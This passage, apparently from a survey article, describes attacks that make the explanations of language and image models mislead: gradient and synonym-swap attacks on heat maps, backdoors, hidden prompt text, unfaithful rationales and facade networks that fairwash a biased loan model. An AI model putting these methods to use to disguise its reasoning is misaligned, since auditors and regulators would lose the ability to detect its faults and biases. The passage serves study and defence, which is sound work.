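# Attacks on the explanations of large language models and other generative transformers

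## What language models offer as explanations, and what counts as an attack on one

In an explanation attack, someone deliberately makes the explanation of an AI model's output mislead its reader, or uses the explanation to harm the system or its data. An explanation here is any output offered as an account of why a model produced its answer, such as a heat map over the words of a question, a paragraph of reasoning or a list of sources. Its reader may be a person or another program. Anyone with something to hide from those readers has a reason to tamper with explanations, because engineers use them to find faults in models, regulators use them in audits, and ordinary users look at them when deciding whether to believe an answer.

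Research on these attacks began with classifiers, which assign each input one label from a fixed list, such as "dog" or "cat" for a photograph. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, generate text. They come with more kinds of explanation than classifiers do, and researchers know less about how those explanations fail under attack.

### How a language model produces its answer

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software running the model draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again, repeating this until the answer is complete.

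Nearly all current large models use the transformer architecture. Its central operation is attention, by which the model combines information from different positions in the text. Each token enters as a vector (a list of numbers), and the vectors for the whole sequence form the rows of a matrix $X$. The model multiplies $X$ by three learned matrices to get queries $Q$, keys $K$ and values $V$. Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability of Large Language Models*, give the next step as

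$$Z = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d_q}}\right)V,$$

where $d_q$ is the length of a query vector. The product $QK^T$ compares each position's query with every position's key, and the softmax function turns each row of comparisons into positive weights that add up to one. Those are the attention weights, and the output for a position is the average of the value vectors under its weights. In a model that generates text, a position can draw only on itself and on earlier positions. A large model repeats the operation in many layers, with several copies (attention heads) side by side in each.

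### The explanations on offer

An attribution gives each part of the input, whether a token, a word or a patch of an image, a score for how much it contributed to the output. Sun (2026), in the doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, writes it as a vector $(a_1, \dots, a_n)$ with one number per input token. The method or program that computes the scores is called the explainer. Some explainers delete or mask a token and measure how much the output changes. Others take the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as the token's vector changes. LIME, a widely used explainer, fits a simple model to the real model's behaviour near the input and takes the scores from the simple model. SHAP averages what a token adds to the output across many subsets of the other tokens. An explainer needs the input, the output and some access to the model, and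 its scores are usually drawn as a heat map. Developers use the scores to look for faults, and auditors use them to check whether a decision rested on something it should not have.

Attention weights look similar on the screen but need no separate computation, because the model already produces them and a program only has to copy them out for a given layer and head. Their main readers are researchers. Some early work treated them as an explanation built into the model, but Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) caution in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that needs the same testing as any other.

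To read a model's internal features, an explainer takes the activations, which are the numbers the network computes at its intermediate layers. It returns a list of features that a person can name, or a circuit, which is a small group of connected components that together do one job. Atakishiyev and colleagues mention circuits that continue repeated patterns and circuits that copy tokens from earlier in the text. These explanations are for specialists who want to know how a model works, or whether it has learned something that does not show in its answers.

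Ordinary users mostly see rationales, explanations in words that the model writes itself. Their order relative to the answer matters. In the notation that Sun uses, a model that answers first and explains afterwards draws an answer $\hat{y}$ and then a rationale $z$:

$$\hat{y} \sim p(\hat{y} \mid x), \qquad z \sim p(z \mid x, \hat{y}).$$

The answer already exists when the rationale begins, so the rationale cannot have caused it. A chain of thought reverses the order. The model first writes a reasoning trace $r$ and then an answer that depends on it:

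$$r \sim p(r \mid x), \qquad \hat{y} \sim p(\hat{y} \mid x, r).$$

Here the trace can influence the answer, because the model generates the answer from text that includes the trace. But $x$ still appears in the second formula, so the answer can also depend on the question alone.

Finally, a source attribution identifies the document or training example an answer came from. In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a collection of documents for relevant passages and adds them to the prompt, and the model uses them to answer, often with citations. These attributions are for readers who want to check a claim without repeating the search. Tracing an answer to training examples requires a different explainer, which uses the model and its training data to estimate how much each example affected the answer. Its readers are more likely to be developers.

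### Faithful and plausible

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what actually produced the output, and plausible if a reader finds it convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg invented an example of how an explanation can be plausible without being faithful. A system explains its answers with a heat map over the text, highlighting random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users find the content-word maps more sensible, so they trust the right answers more and perform better with the system, even though the highlighted text had nothing to do with how the model decided.

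Good results with users are therefore no evidence of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people can't judge faithfulness by inspection either, because anyone who already understood the model's decision would not need the explanation, so researchers use indirect tests. Sun describes two common ones for attributions: removing the highest-scoring tokens to see whether the model's confidence drops, and keeping only those tokens to see whether the prediction stays the same. Both tests give the model damaged text unlike its usual input, so a change in its output may come from the damage rather than from the loss of those particular words. Tests for rationales have their own assumptions, and Sun considers measuring faithfulness an open problem for every kind of explanation.

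When language models explain their own answers, they tend towards plausibility more than faithfulness. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) attributes this to how developers train them, and describes such explanations as plausible by default. An adversary who wants to falsify a rationale therefore has less work to do, because the model already writes convincing prose. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) points out that work on hallucination often uses "faithful" in a different sense, to mean that an output agrees with the user's input. An answer can be faithful in that sense, as a correct summary is, while its explanation misstates how the model arrived at it.

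### Two basic attacks

Write $f$ for the model, $x$ for the input, $f(x)$ for the output and $g(f, x)$ for the explanation. The notation comes from the survey of the field by Baniecki and Biecek (2023), *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*. It makes plain that an explanation depends on the model, the input and the explainer $g$, and an adversary may be able to change any of them. Take the input first, and let $x'$ be an altered version of $x$. In a prediction-preserving attack, the output stays as it was and the explanation changes:

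$$f(x') \approx f(x), \qquad g(f, x') \neq g(f, x).$$

In an explanation-preserving attack, the output changes and the explanation does not:

$$f(x') \neq f(x), \qquad g(f, x') \approx g(f, x).$$

Suppose a model screens loan applications and refuses one because of the applicant's postcode. A lender who expects an audit would want the first attack, which leaves the refusal in place but makes the heat map highlight the income figure instead of the postcode. A fraudster would want the second, in which an inserted phrase turns a refusal into an approval while the heat map still highlights the income figure, so a clerk who checks the map sees nothing odd.

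The names of the two attacks come from Noppel (2026), *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Adversarial Environments*, which adds a dual attack, where the adversary changes the output and the explanation together. In some attacks, the adversary learns something from an accurate explanation, such as whether a certain record was in the training data. *SoK: Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI* (2026) surveys this family of attacks.

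When an attack changes a classifier's label but preserves its explanation, it is fairly easy to tell that the explanation is false. Noppel and Wressnegger point out in *SoK: Explainable Machine Learning in Adversarial Environments* (2024) that if the label changes from "dog" to "cat", the explanation has to account for "cat" instead. An explanation that stays the same has very likely missed whatever caused the change.

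The prediction-preserving attack is less clear-cut, because it shows that an explanation is false only if similar inputs with similar outputs always involve similar reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg find that much of the literature relies on this assumption, but it can fail. A small edit might leave the output unchanged but alter the computation behind it, in which case the new explanation could be accurate. Baniecki and Biecek make a related point about the earliest attacks on image explanations, which they say succeeded because the network itself was fragile. An experiment in which the explanation changes but the output does not therefore shows that the explanation is unstable, but a further test is needed to show that it is also unfaithful.

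### Other places an adversary can act

The input is the most convenient place to interfere, but not the only one. Baniecki and Biecek sort the common attacks into ten types according to whether the adversary changes the data, the model or the explainer. Several involve a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that someone plants in a model and that appears when the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger.

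| Attack | What the adversary changes | Effect on the output | Effect on the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial example | The input | About the same | Changes |
| Data poisoning, biased sampling | The data from which the explainer computes | None, since the model is untouched | Changes |
| Data poisoning in training | The training data, and through them the model | Not part of the definition | Changes |
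| Backdoor, fooling | Training data and model, plus a trigger in the input | About the same | Changes |
| Backdoor, red herring | As above | Changes | Changes, to draw attention away |
| Backdoor, full disguise | As above | Changes | About the same |
| Model manipulation | The model's weights | About the same on all inputs | Changes on all inputs |
| Adversarial model, against single explanations | The whole model, by substitution | About the same on all inputs | Changes on at least one input |
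| Adversarial model, against fairness measures | The whole model, by substitution | About the same on all inputs | The fairness score changes |
| Trust manipulation | The explainer | None, since the model is untouched | Changes, while still imitating the model's outputs |

Full disguise is the attack in the survey's list that preserves the explanation. Most of the others keep the output and change the explanation, which suits an adversary who wants to pass an audit.

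An attacker can also target how explanations are displayed. Noppel and Wressnegger consider an adversary who controls the whole system and so does not need to fool an explainer. A company that runs a biased model on its own servers can show customers explanations computed from a second, unbiased model. In a chatbot, this adversary would also control the software that decides which citations or parts of a chain of thought appear on the screen.

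### Attack and ordinary error

Explanations can be wrong even when no one is attacking them. A heat map with a few hundred numbers summarizes a computation with billions of parameters, so it must lose information, and different computations must sometimes produce the same map. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude from this that every explanation method will misdescribe the model on some inputs, so no method would pass a yes-or-no test of faithfulness. They propose asking instead how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs.

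The ordinary error in explanations is considerable, even when nobody has tampered with them. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six attribution methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, on a scale where 1 means two methods put the features in the same order and 0 means their orders are unrelated. The methods differ in choices that users rarely see, such as how to represent an absent feature. One method replaces it with zero, another with an average value, and a third with a value drawn from other examples, so each measures something slightly different.

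An attack exploits this gap or widens it. Noppel and Wressnegger locate the weakness in the separation between the model and an explainer applied afterwards. Because the two can diverge, an adversary can push the prediction and the explanation in different directions. An attack differs from an error in being deliberate, but the deliberate act can be slight. A lender who ran six honest explanation methods and published only the most flattering map would mislead the auditor without altering the input or the model.

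Intent can also be hard to establish. Some developers train models with an extra penalty that pushes the explanation towards what a human expert would highlight, hoping that the model will then attend to the right things. Noppel notes how closely this resembles an attack on the model. The training may correct the model's reasoning, or it may only teach the model to produce the explanation its developers wanted to see. In experiments, therefore, a measure of an attack's success means little unless it is compared with how much explanations vary when nobody interferes.

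### Why generated text is harder to explain

A classifier makes one decision, and $g(f, x)$ explains that decision. A language model makes one for every token it writes, each depending on the prompt and on everything written so far. With a prompt of 200 tokens and an answer of 100, an explainer that scores every earlier token at every step returns 24,950 numbers. To show a reader one heat map, someone has to decide how to combine them. A natural choice is to explain the log-probability of the entire answer, which is a sum over its tokens:

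$$\log p(y \mid x) = \sum_{t} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

But this sum counts the deciding word ("rejected") together with all the polite words around it, and weighting the words differently can produce a different map. Each such choice gives an adversary more ways to manipulate the explanation. According to Sun, attribution methods have also only recently been adapted to outputs of many tokens.

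A classifier gives the same output every time for an input $x$, but a language model that samples can give different answers to the same prompt. The explanation then depends on which answer $y$ the model gave, so strictly one should write $g(f, x, y)$. Sampling also makes it unclear what "same output" means in the definitions of the attacks. Noppel and Wressnegger measure whether a manipulated classifier still behaves like the original by the share of inputs on which both choose the same label. If the test required the same text instead, a language model could fail to match itself on two successive runs. Experimenters therefore have to compare meanings or probabilities, and the strictness of that comparison partly determines how successful an attack appears. Rationales also vary from run to run, which makes a falsified one harder to notice.

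When a language model writes a rationale for its own answer, $f$ and $g$ are the same network, whereas an attribution explainer is a separate program that an auditor can at least inspect or replace. Retraining the model to change its answers may therefore change its explanations at the same time, and hostile text in the prompt can influence both. Even without an adversary, the rationale is not guaranteed to be faithful. Atakishiyev and colleagues write that a model has access to its hidden states and the input text but not, directly, to its own reasoning. They give the example of a model that explains a sum by starting with 10 apples, subtracting the 3 eaten and adding 5 more to get 12. A reader can check the arithmetic but can't tell from the text whether the model followed those steps or recognised a familiar exercise and recalled its answer.

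### What researchers have attacked so far

Little of the early evidence concerns large language models or other generative transformers. Baniecki and Biecek surveyed more than 50 papers and listed 25 works on attacks, 24 of which used images or tabular data. They named transformers as one gap for future research and other types of data, including language, as another. They also counted language-specific attacks among those that no published defence clearly addressed.

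That was the position in 2023, and the focus of research has shifted slowly since. The experiments in Noppel's 2026 thesis attack image classifiers and a detector of malicious Android apps. Such results do not automatically carry over to text, because an adversary can shift every pixel of a photograph by an amount too small to see, whereas a token either changes or stays the same, and a reader can see a changed word. The one attack on language in the survey's list, by Sinha and colleagues in 2021, worked within that limit. It targeted DistilBERT and RoBERTa, two transformers far smaller than today's chatbots, which were used to classify film reviews and news stories.

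## Changing the input so that attribution scores mislead

The first explanation attacks edited the input and left the model unchanged. They work best on photographs, where an attacker can change every pixel slightly, and they usually target attributions computed from gradients.

### From gradients to scores

Let $S(x)$ be the score that a classifier gives its predicted class for the input $x$, before the softmax function turns scores into probabilities. Gradient attribution measures how fast $S$ changes when a single input number $x_j$ changes. Dropping the sign and dividing by the total gives each input its share:

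$$a_j = \frac{|\partial S/\partial x_j|}{\sum_i |\partial S/\partial x_i|}.$$

Each text token enters the model as a vector, so the explainer sums the absolute gradients over the vector's entries to get one score per token.

A gradient describes only the immediate surroundings of $x$. Suppose a score rises in step with some feature until the feature reaches 1, then stays level, and the feature's value happens to be 3. The gradient there is zero, so the map shows the feature as irrelevant even though it earned the whole score. Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), deals with this by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input $b$ to $x$:

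$$a_j = (x_j - b_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S\big(b + t(x-b)\big)}{\partial x_j}\,dt.$$

With a baseline of 0, the gradient in the example is 1 for the first third of the line and 0 for the rest, so the feature gets $3 \times \tfrac13 = 1$, which matches its actual contribution. The scores always add up to $S(x) - S(b)$, a property that Sarpong and Commey list as completeness. But text has no obvious neutral input to choose as the baseline. Experimenters have used a vector of zeros or the padding token that fills up short sentences, and the two can give different maps for the same sentence.

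### Moving the map and keeping the label

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, set the attack up as a search for a small change $\delta$ to an image:

$$\max_\delta\; D\big(g(f,x),\, g(f,x+\delta)\big) \quad \text{with} \quad \max_j|\delta_j| \le \epsilon \quad \text{and the same predicted label.}$$

Here $D$ measures how far apart two explanations are. The search runs as follows.

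1. The attacker chooses $D$. One version lowers the scores of the pixels that ranked highest at first, another pushes the map's centre of mass as far as possible, and a targeted version gathers the scores in a region of the attacker's choice.
2. The attacker computes the gradient of $D$ with respect to the pixels and moves every pixel one small step in the direction that increases $D$.
3. Any pixel that has strayed more than $\epsilon$ from its original value goes back to the limit.
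4. After 300 rounds, the attacker discards the intermediate images whose label has changed and keeps the one with the largest $D$.

Step 2 requires second derivatives, because the explanation it adjusts is already a gradient. Those derivatives are zero almost everywhere in networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. The attacker therefore replaces the units with a smooth approximation during the search and tests the finished image on the real network.

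In one targeted example, a picture of a trailer truck kept its label while the highlighted area moved to a cloud above the truck. Ghorbani and colleagues tested the other two versions of the attack on SqueezeNet, a small image classifier, using 512 ImageNet photographs. Both versions changed the maps far more than random noise of the same size did, and integrated gradients was the hardest of the three main explainers to attack. But noise alone, which shifted each pixel's value up or down at random by $\epsilon = 8$, left fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels in the top 1,000. The overall shape of the map hardly changed, so counting top pixels can overstate how damaged an explanation would look to a person.

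They also attacked influence functions, which explain a prediction by the training examples that affected it most. After a single step of the same size, an average of only 2 of the original 5 most influential training images remained in the top 5.

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed that an attacker can dictate the entire map. Given a target map $h^t$, they minimised

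$$\|g(f,x+\delta) - h^t\|^2 + \gamma\,\|f(x+\delta) - f(x)\|^2,$$

where $\gamma$ sets how strictly the output has to stay put. After a few thousand steps, a photograph of a dog had the explanation of a photograph of a cat. In another case the heat map spelled out a message that the explanation had been manipulated. They attacked 100 images for each of six explainers on the classifier VGG-16, integrated gradients included. No label changed, and the typical change in the output was around a thousandth.

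### Why the output can stay still while the gradient turns

Inputs that give the same output form a surface, and the gradient at each point is perpendicular to it. On a flat surface, the gradient would point the same way everywhere. Dombrowski and colleagues traced the weakness of gradient-based attribution scores to surfaces that bend sharply. An attacker can move the input along such a surface to change the gradient's direction without changing the output.

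Two variables are enough to see this. Take

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + 0.01\sin(200x_2),$$

with the sine in radians. At the point $(0.5,\ 0)$ the output is 0.5 and the gradient is $(1, 2)$, so gradient attribution gives $x_2$ two thirds of the credit. Now move to $(0.49,\ 0.00785)$. The sine term has risen to 0.01, the output is again 0.5, and the gradient is $(1, 0)$. All the credit goes to $x_1$, after a move of about a hundredth in each variable. The ripple in $x_2$ never adds more than 0.01 to the output, but it is steep, and a gradient registers only steepness.

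The integrated gradients scores barely change between the two points, because averaging the gradient along the line from the baseline flattens the ripple. With a baseline of $(0, 0)$, the scores are $(0.5,\ 0)$ at the first point and $(0.49,\ 0.01)$ at the second. This is consistent with the finding that integrated gradients was the hardest to attack. Real networks mix their inputs in ways this function does not, which makes it possible for Dombrowski and colleagues' attack on integrated gradients to succeed.

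They also proved a limit on the damage. Write $n$ for the gradient scaled to length one, $d(p,q)$ for the distance from $p$ to $q$ measured along the surface, and $\lambda_{\max}$ for the sharpest bend nearby. For smooth networks, under mild conditions,

$$\|n(p) - n(q)\| \le |\lambda_{\max}|\, d(p,q).$$

In the example, the curve of constant output bends at the second point like a circle of radius 0.0025, so a tiny step is enough to change the gradient's direction. ReLU networks are even more vulnerable because their surfaces of constant output consist of flat pieces joined at kinks, where the gradient jumps. Smoothing the network limits the attack and is the starting point for several defences.

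The number of inputs matters too. To a first approximation, a change $\delta$ to the input alters the gradient by $H\delta$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. Ghorbani and colleagues showed for a simple model that this effect grows with the number of inputs, because thousands of invisible changes can add up. As expected, their attack had less effect on the small images in CIFAR-10 than on the larger ones in ImageNet.

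Both maps in the two-variable example show steepness correctly. Ghorbani and colleagues likewise say that, in their own results, the explainer correctly measures the network's sensitivity at both images. The maps mislead readers who take steepness for the reason behind the decision, which is how people commonly read a heat map.

### Words instead of pixels

Tokens in text cannot change by a small amount, so an attacker searches lists of synonyms for replacements, using rules meant to preserve meaning and grammar.

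*Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers* (Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack called TextExplanationFooler, which needs only the model's outputs and their explanations. It first masks each word in turn and ranks the words by how much the explanation changes. It then works down the ranking, trying 15 synonyms for each word, skipping function words such as "the" and allowing only synonyms with the same part of speech. Among the synonyms that preserve the label, it keeps the one that moves the explanation furthest from the original. It stops once it has replaced a set share of the words.

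The attack was tested on classifiers built from three older kinds of network and three transformers (BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet), using news, reviews and fake-news articles from five datasets. It beat random synonym swaps on every dataset, model and explainer. No architecture stood out as safer for the two gradient methods. Attention weights in the transformers were somewhat more robust, though less so in BERT's later layers.

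Two of their examples show that the effect can be strong and that the rules for swapping words are loose. In a film review, "excitement" became "arousal" and "power" became "wattage". The classifier stayed 99% confident, but the correlation between the old and new integrated gradients scores was only 0.18. In a news story about a military base in Romania, the correlation fell to −0.07, but one of the swaps turned "Rumsfeld" into "Clinton". Because that swap changes who the story is about, a faithful explanation might well change too.

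Ivankay and colleagues also compiled lists of the most common replacements, which an attacker can apply without querying the model. These replacements changed explanations more than random ones did. However, a human reader would notice substitutions such as "cinematographic" for "movie", "avowed" for "said" and "tar" for "oil".

Sinha, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing*, built a similar attack a year earlier that also limited how far the sentence's overall meaning could drift. They measured the rank correlation between the attribution scores before and after the attack, and compared it with the correlation for random swaps that met the same rules. The table gives their results for integrated gradients when the attack changed fewer than 10% of the words. The third model is a version of BERT trained to resist attacks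 that change its predicted labels.

| Model | Film reviews, attack | Film reviews, random swaps | News, attack | News, random swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| RoBERTa | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| BERT, adversarially trained | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.38 | 0.63 |

For DistilBERT on film reviews, simply swapping words causes more than half of the drop from a perfect score of 1, and the attacker's skill accounts for the remaining 0.15. The adversarially trained model had the least stable explanations of the three, so protecting a model's labels does not necessarily protect its heat maps. LIME, which does not use gradients, was about as easy to disturb.

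The edits make the text less fluent. Sinha and colleagues used a small GPT-2 model to measure perplexity, which is higher when a language model assigns a text lower probability. It rose from 131 for the original film reviews to about 287 for the versions that fooled DistilBERT. The edits can also lower the classifier's confidence. In their example, three word swaps turn "a sometimes tedious film" into the ungrammatical "a occasionally exasperating flick". The label stays negative, but the classifier's confidence falls from 98% to 57%. Such a large drop means that the model's assessment has changed, so a changed explanation does not prove that the new explanation is false. RoBERTa's lower correlations are better evidence because its confidence stayed at 98% after four swaps.

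### Image transformers

More recent attacks returned to images, this time targeting transformers. In *EXIAA*, Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo (2025) mislead the explainer in a single step, without computing any gradients themselves. They take the class that the model ranks second for an image, such as "cat" for a photograph of a dog, and find the picture that the model most confidently classifies as a cat. They then use the explainer to identify the most important parts of the cat picture, and blend them faintly into the dog photograph at the same positions.

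The method worked better on ViT-B16, a transformer, than on ResNet-18, an older convolutional network. One test used DeepLIFT SHAP as the explainer, with the cat's values blended in at 3% strength and the top 10% of its features used. On the transformer, the total change in the scores was 72% of the original map's total, compared with 32% for random noise. On ResNet-18, the figures were 38% and 35%, and with only the top 1% of features, noise changed the scores more than the attack did. The transformer's predictions were also more stable than ResNet-18's, which makes the changes in its explanations harder to notice. The comparison covers only one transformer and one convolutional network, which differ in size as well as architecture.

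CLIP is closer to a language model, although it writes no text. It turns images and captions into vectors in a shared space, and a program labels an image by picking the caption whose vector is nearest. CLIP also produces a vector for each patch of the image, and comparing these with a caption's vector gives a heat map. *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (Babadi and Karimipour, 2026) attacks this map with a method called X-Shift. Because the map shows similarities, the argument about gradients changing direction does not apply to it directly.

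X-Shift adds up four terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{xai}} + \lambda_{\text{pred}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} + \lambda_{\text{patch}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{patch}} + \lambda_{\text{ent}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{entropy}}.$$

The attack has four goals. The first is to make the best-matching image patches more similar to a caption the attacker chooses, and the other patches less similar. The second is to preserve the original label. The third is to make each patch match the attacker's caption better than any other caption, and the fourth is to concentrate the attribution map in a few places. After every step, the attacker keeps only the largest pixel changes and undoes the rest. In one example, CLIP still labels a picture "bench" while the map shifts towards the background.

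The attack moved the map more on some datasets than on others, and mostly failed to move it on Flickr30k. Babadi and Karimipour took the highest-scoring patches before and after the attack and divided the number in both sets by the number in at least one. Across three sizes of CLIP, this overlap was 0.45 to 0.55 on ImageNet, 0.56 to 0.61 on MS-COCO and 0.73 to 0.87 on Flickr30k. The overlap is lower than the share of top patches that stayed where they were. For two sets of equal size, an overlap of 0.45 means that 62% stayed, and 0.87 means that 93% did.

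The rest of the evidence has problems too. To show that predictions held steady, Babadi and Karimipour report that no caption's probability changed by more than 0.004. But in their comparison with ordinary attacks, which did flip the label, the largest change was only 0.006, and some flips came with changes of 0.0014, so a change of 0.004 or less does not rule out a different answer. Their test of the separate terms is also hard to reconcile with their conclusion that the terms protecting the prediction cannot move the map by themselves. The variant testing those terms gave the lowest overlap (0.72, against 0.79 for the full attack), which means the map moved most. A likely reason is that this variant included the third term, which acts on the patches directly.

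They also write in their introduction that X-Shift requires no access to the model's parameters, but their threat model gives the attacker gradients, and computing those ordinarily takes a copy of the weights. This is no obstacle for CLIP, whose weights are public, but it would be for a model that people can reach only through a company's interface.

### What carries over to generated text

All of these experiments explain a single choice among fixed labels. With a chatbot, someone first has to decide which output token to explain, and an attacker can exploit that decision. For example, a web page might contain hidden text meant to make a travel assistant recommend a certain hotel. The assistant would begin "I recommend" with or without the hidden text, so a heat map for the first token is unlikely to highlight it. *Localize and Neutralize* (2026), a paper on defending models that accept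 images, calls this problem token alignment and describes attacks that deliberately make the model begin with innocent words. A defence built on first-token scores still made such attacks succeed much less often.

The alternative is to explain the whole answer. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) does this by attributing the summed log-probability of all the output tokens to the input, where it leaves out tokens such as punctuation and formatting marks. For gradient scores, the pooled result is a sum over the answer:

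$$\frac{\partial \log p(y \mid x)}{\partial x_j} = \sum_t \frac{\partial \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\partial x_j}.$$

Suppose a prompt word has a gradient of +2 for one output token and −2 for another. Its score is 0 if the explainer sums the gradients and then takes the absolute value, but 4 if it takes the absolute values before summing.

The length of an answer can also mislead any explainer that sums attribution scores over it. Suppose that, when the lender's model rejects an applicant because of a postcode, the postcode contributes 3 to the token "rejected" and nothing to the other tokens, while the applicant's name contributes 0.1 to every token. The postcode leads by 3 to 1 in a 10-token reply, but the name leads by 10 to 3 in a 100-token reply. Adding "please answer in detail" to the prompt could therefore lower the postcode's rank without changing the decision, and this requires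 no optimisation.

How much an attacker can change the prompt also depends on how strictly a test defines "the same output". If an edit makes each of 100 answer tokens 1% less likely, the probability of the whole answer falls to 37% of what it was, although the model may still reject the application.

The amount of computation seems manageable for anyone who has the weights. Running TextExplanationFooler on a 200-word prompt and replacing 20 words would take 200 explanations to rank the words and at least 300 to test synonyms. Integrated gradients with 50 steps per explanation would therefore need at least 25,000 gradient computations. For models that accept images, the attacker can again use small pixel changes, and the geometric argument applies to gradient maps of those pixels.

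Chatbots sample their answers, so comparing one answer from before a word is replaced with one from after shows very little, as Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*. Their method samples many answers to the original prompt and many to a version in which a close neighbour replaces one token. It measures how similar the original answers are to each other and to the new ones, and counts only a difference between those two sets of similarities as an effect of the token. If the original answers have an average similarity of 0.85 to each other and 0.84 to the new ones, the token may not matter at all. Measuring how much an attack shifts a chatbot's heat map requires the same control, with repeated maps for the unchanged prompt to show how much the map varies without an attack.

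No published attack is known to falsify the attribution scores of a current large generative model by altering the input while keeping the answer the same. The closest test, in *AttnTrace* (2025), had a different goal and used a different kind of score. *AttnTrace* uses attention weights to trace a language model's answer back to passages in its prompt, and it tested whether a planted passage could dictate the answer and still receive little attention. The attacker optimised the passage for both aims and had an easier target than usual, because the tracer was restricted to one layer of the model. Even so, the attacker struggled to push the attention measure below 0.3 and still get the intended answer. Changing the output while hiding the cause is harder than changing attribution scores while keeping the output the same, because the planted text has to influence the model to work.

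## Changing the model so that attribution scores mislead

Whoever trains, fine-tunes or serves a model can build in a deception once that affects every explanation readers compute, whereas an attacker who edits inputs has to disturb explanations one at a time. Changing the model is also a more realistic way for a lender to mislead a regulator, who chooses the test inputs and would not let the lender edit them. Researchers use the term "fairwashing" for falsifying explanations to make an unfair model look fair.

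### A second network that supplies the gradients

Gradient attribution registers only steepness, so a developer can falsify it by adding a term that is steep but always small. Suppose the lender's model computes a refusal score $f(p, m) = 2p$. Here $p$ is 1 for applicants from a disfavoured postcode and 0 for everyone else, and $m$ is income in whole thousands of pounds, which has no influence. The lender now adds a ripple:

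$$\tilde f(p, m) = 2p + 0.01\sin(200\pi m).$$

The sine is zero at every whole number, so every applicant's score is unchanged. But the slope in $m$ at those points is $0.01 \times 200\pi \approx 6.28$, compared with a slope of 2 in $p$. Gradient attribution previously assigned all the credit to the postcode, and now assigns 76% to income. Language models can be manipulated in the same way. Each token enters the model as one of a fixed list of vectors, so the model's behaviour between those vectors never affects an answer, but it does affect the gradient.

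In principle, the trick does not work on integrated gradients. For an applicant with $p = 1$ and $m = 30$ and a baseline of zeros, the ripple starts and ends at zero, so income gets a score of 0 and the postcode gets 2. In practice, a program samples the slope at a few points along the line. With ten equal steps, it would sample at $m = 3, 6, \dots, 30$, where the slope is always 6.28, and give income a score of 188.

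Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, did this to real text classifiers. They trained a small transformer $g$, which they call a facade model, to minimise

$$-\lambda\sum_{j \in A} a_j - H\big(g(y \mid x)\big),$$

where $a_j$ is the share of the attribution that falls on token $j$, $A$ is the set of tokens the developer wants to highlight, and $\lambda$ is 1,000. The entropy $H$ is largest when $g$ rates all labels as equally likely, so the facade learns to have steep gradients and no opinion. Adding its outputs to those of the original model gives a merged model with the original's answers and the facade's gradients.

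The two networks need not remain visibly separate. Wang and colleagues placed them side by side in each layer, so that every weight matrix became

$$\begin{pmatrix} W_{\text{orig}} & 0 \\ 0 & W_g \end{pmatrix}.$$

The original model was BERT-base, and the merged model was the size of BERT-large and ran on BERT-large's standard code. A developer could hide the pattern by shuffling the rows and columns and filling the zeros with faint noise, though Wang and colleagues tried this only in preliminary experiments.

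The table gives the percentage of inputs on which the first word got the highest score, before and after merging the model with a facade trained to highlight that word. The inference task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and the biography task is to decide whether a person is a surgeon or a physician.

| Task | Gradient, original | Gradient, merged | Integrated gradients, original | Integrated gradients, merged |
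|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 8.3 | 99.5 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| Inference | 0.6 | 98.3 | 0.3 | 2.5 |
| Question answering | 0.5 | 49.0 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| Biographies | 5.8 | 97.4 | 1.0 | 2.9 |

The merged models chose the same label as the originals on 99% of film reviews and 98% of inference problems. Question answering was harder to manipulate. A second facade, which highlighted function words such as "the", made one of them the top-ranked word for only 41% of questions, and the share of exactly correct answers fell from 77.0% to 73.4%.

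Adding the facade barely changed the integrated gradients scores. The method gives the first word the top score when applied to the facade alone, but the facade's scores are too small to outweigh the original model's. When Wang and colleagues first fine-tuned the original model to have small gradients, the first word got the top score in 48% of film reviews, but still in only 6% of inference problems.

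The researchers had removed most of the female surgeons and male physicians from the biographies so that the classifier would rely on gender. With plain gradients, the average score of pronouns such as "he" and "her" was 15% above that of a typical token before the classifier was merged with the facade, and 56% below it afterwards. Integrated gradients still exposed the bias. The facade had been trained on film reviews, so a developer could train one and attach it to many models.

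Small mismatches would add up over a chatbot's answer. If a facade had an independent 2% chance of changing the model's top choice at each token, only 13% of 100-token answers would keep their exact wording.

### Recognising the explainer's queries

A facade does nothing to LIME and SHAP, because they use only the model's outputs. To explain a prediction, LIME makes many altered copies of the input. With a table of numbers it adds random noise to each value, and with text it deletes random words. It runs the model on every copy and fits a linear model to the results by minimising

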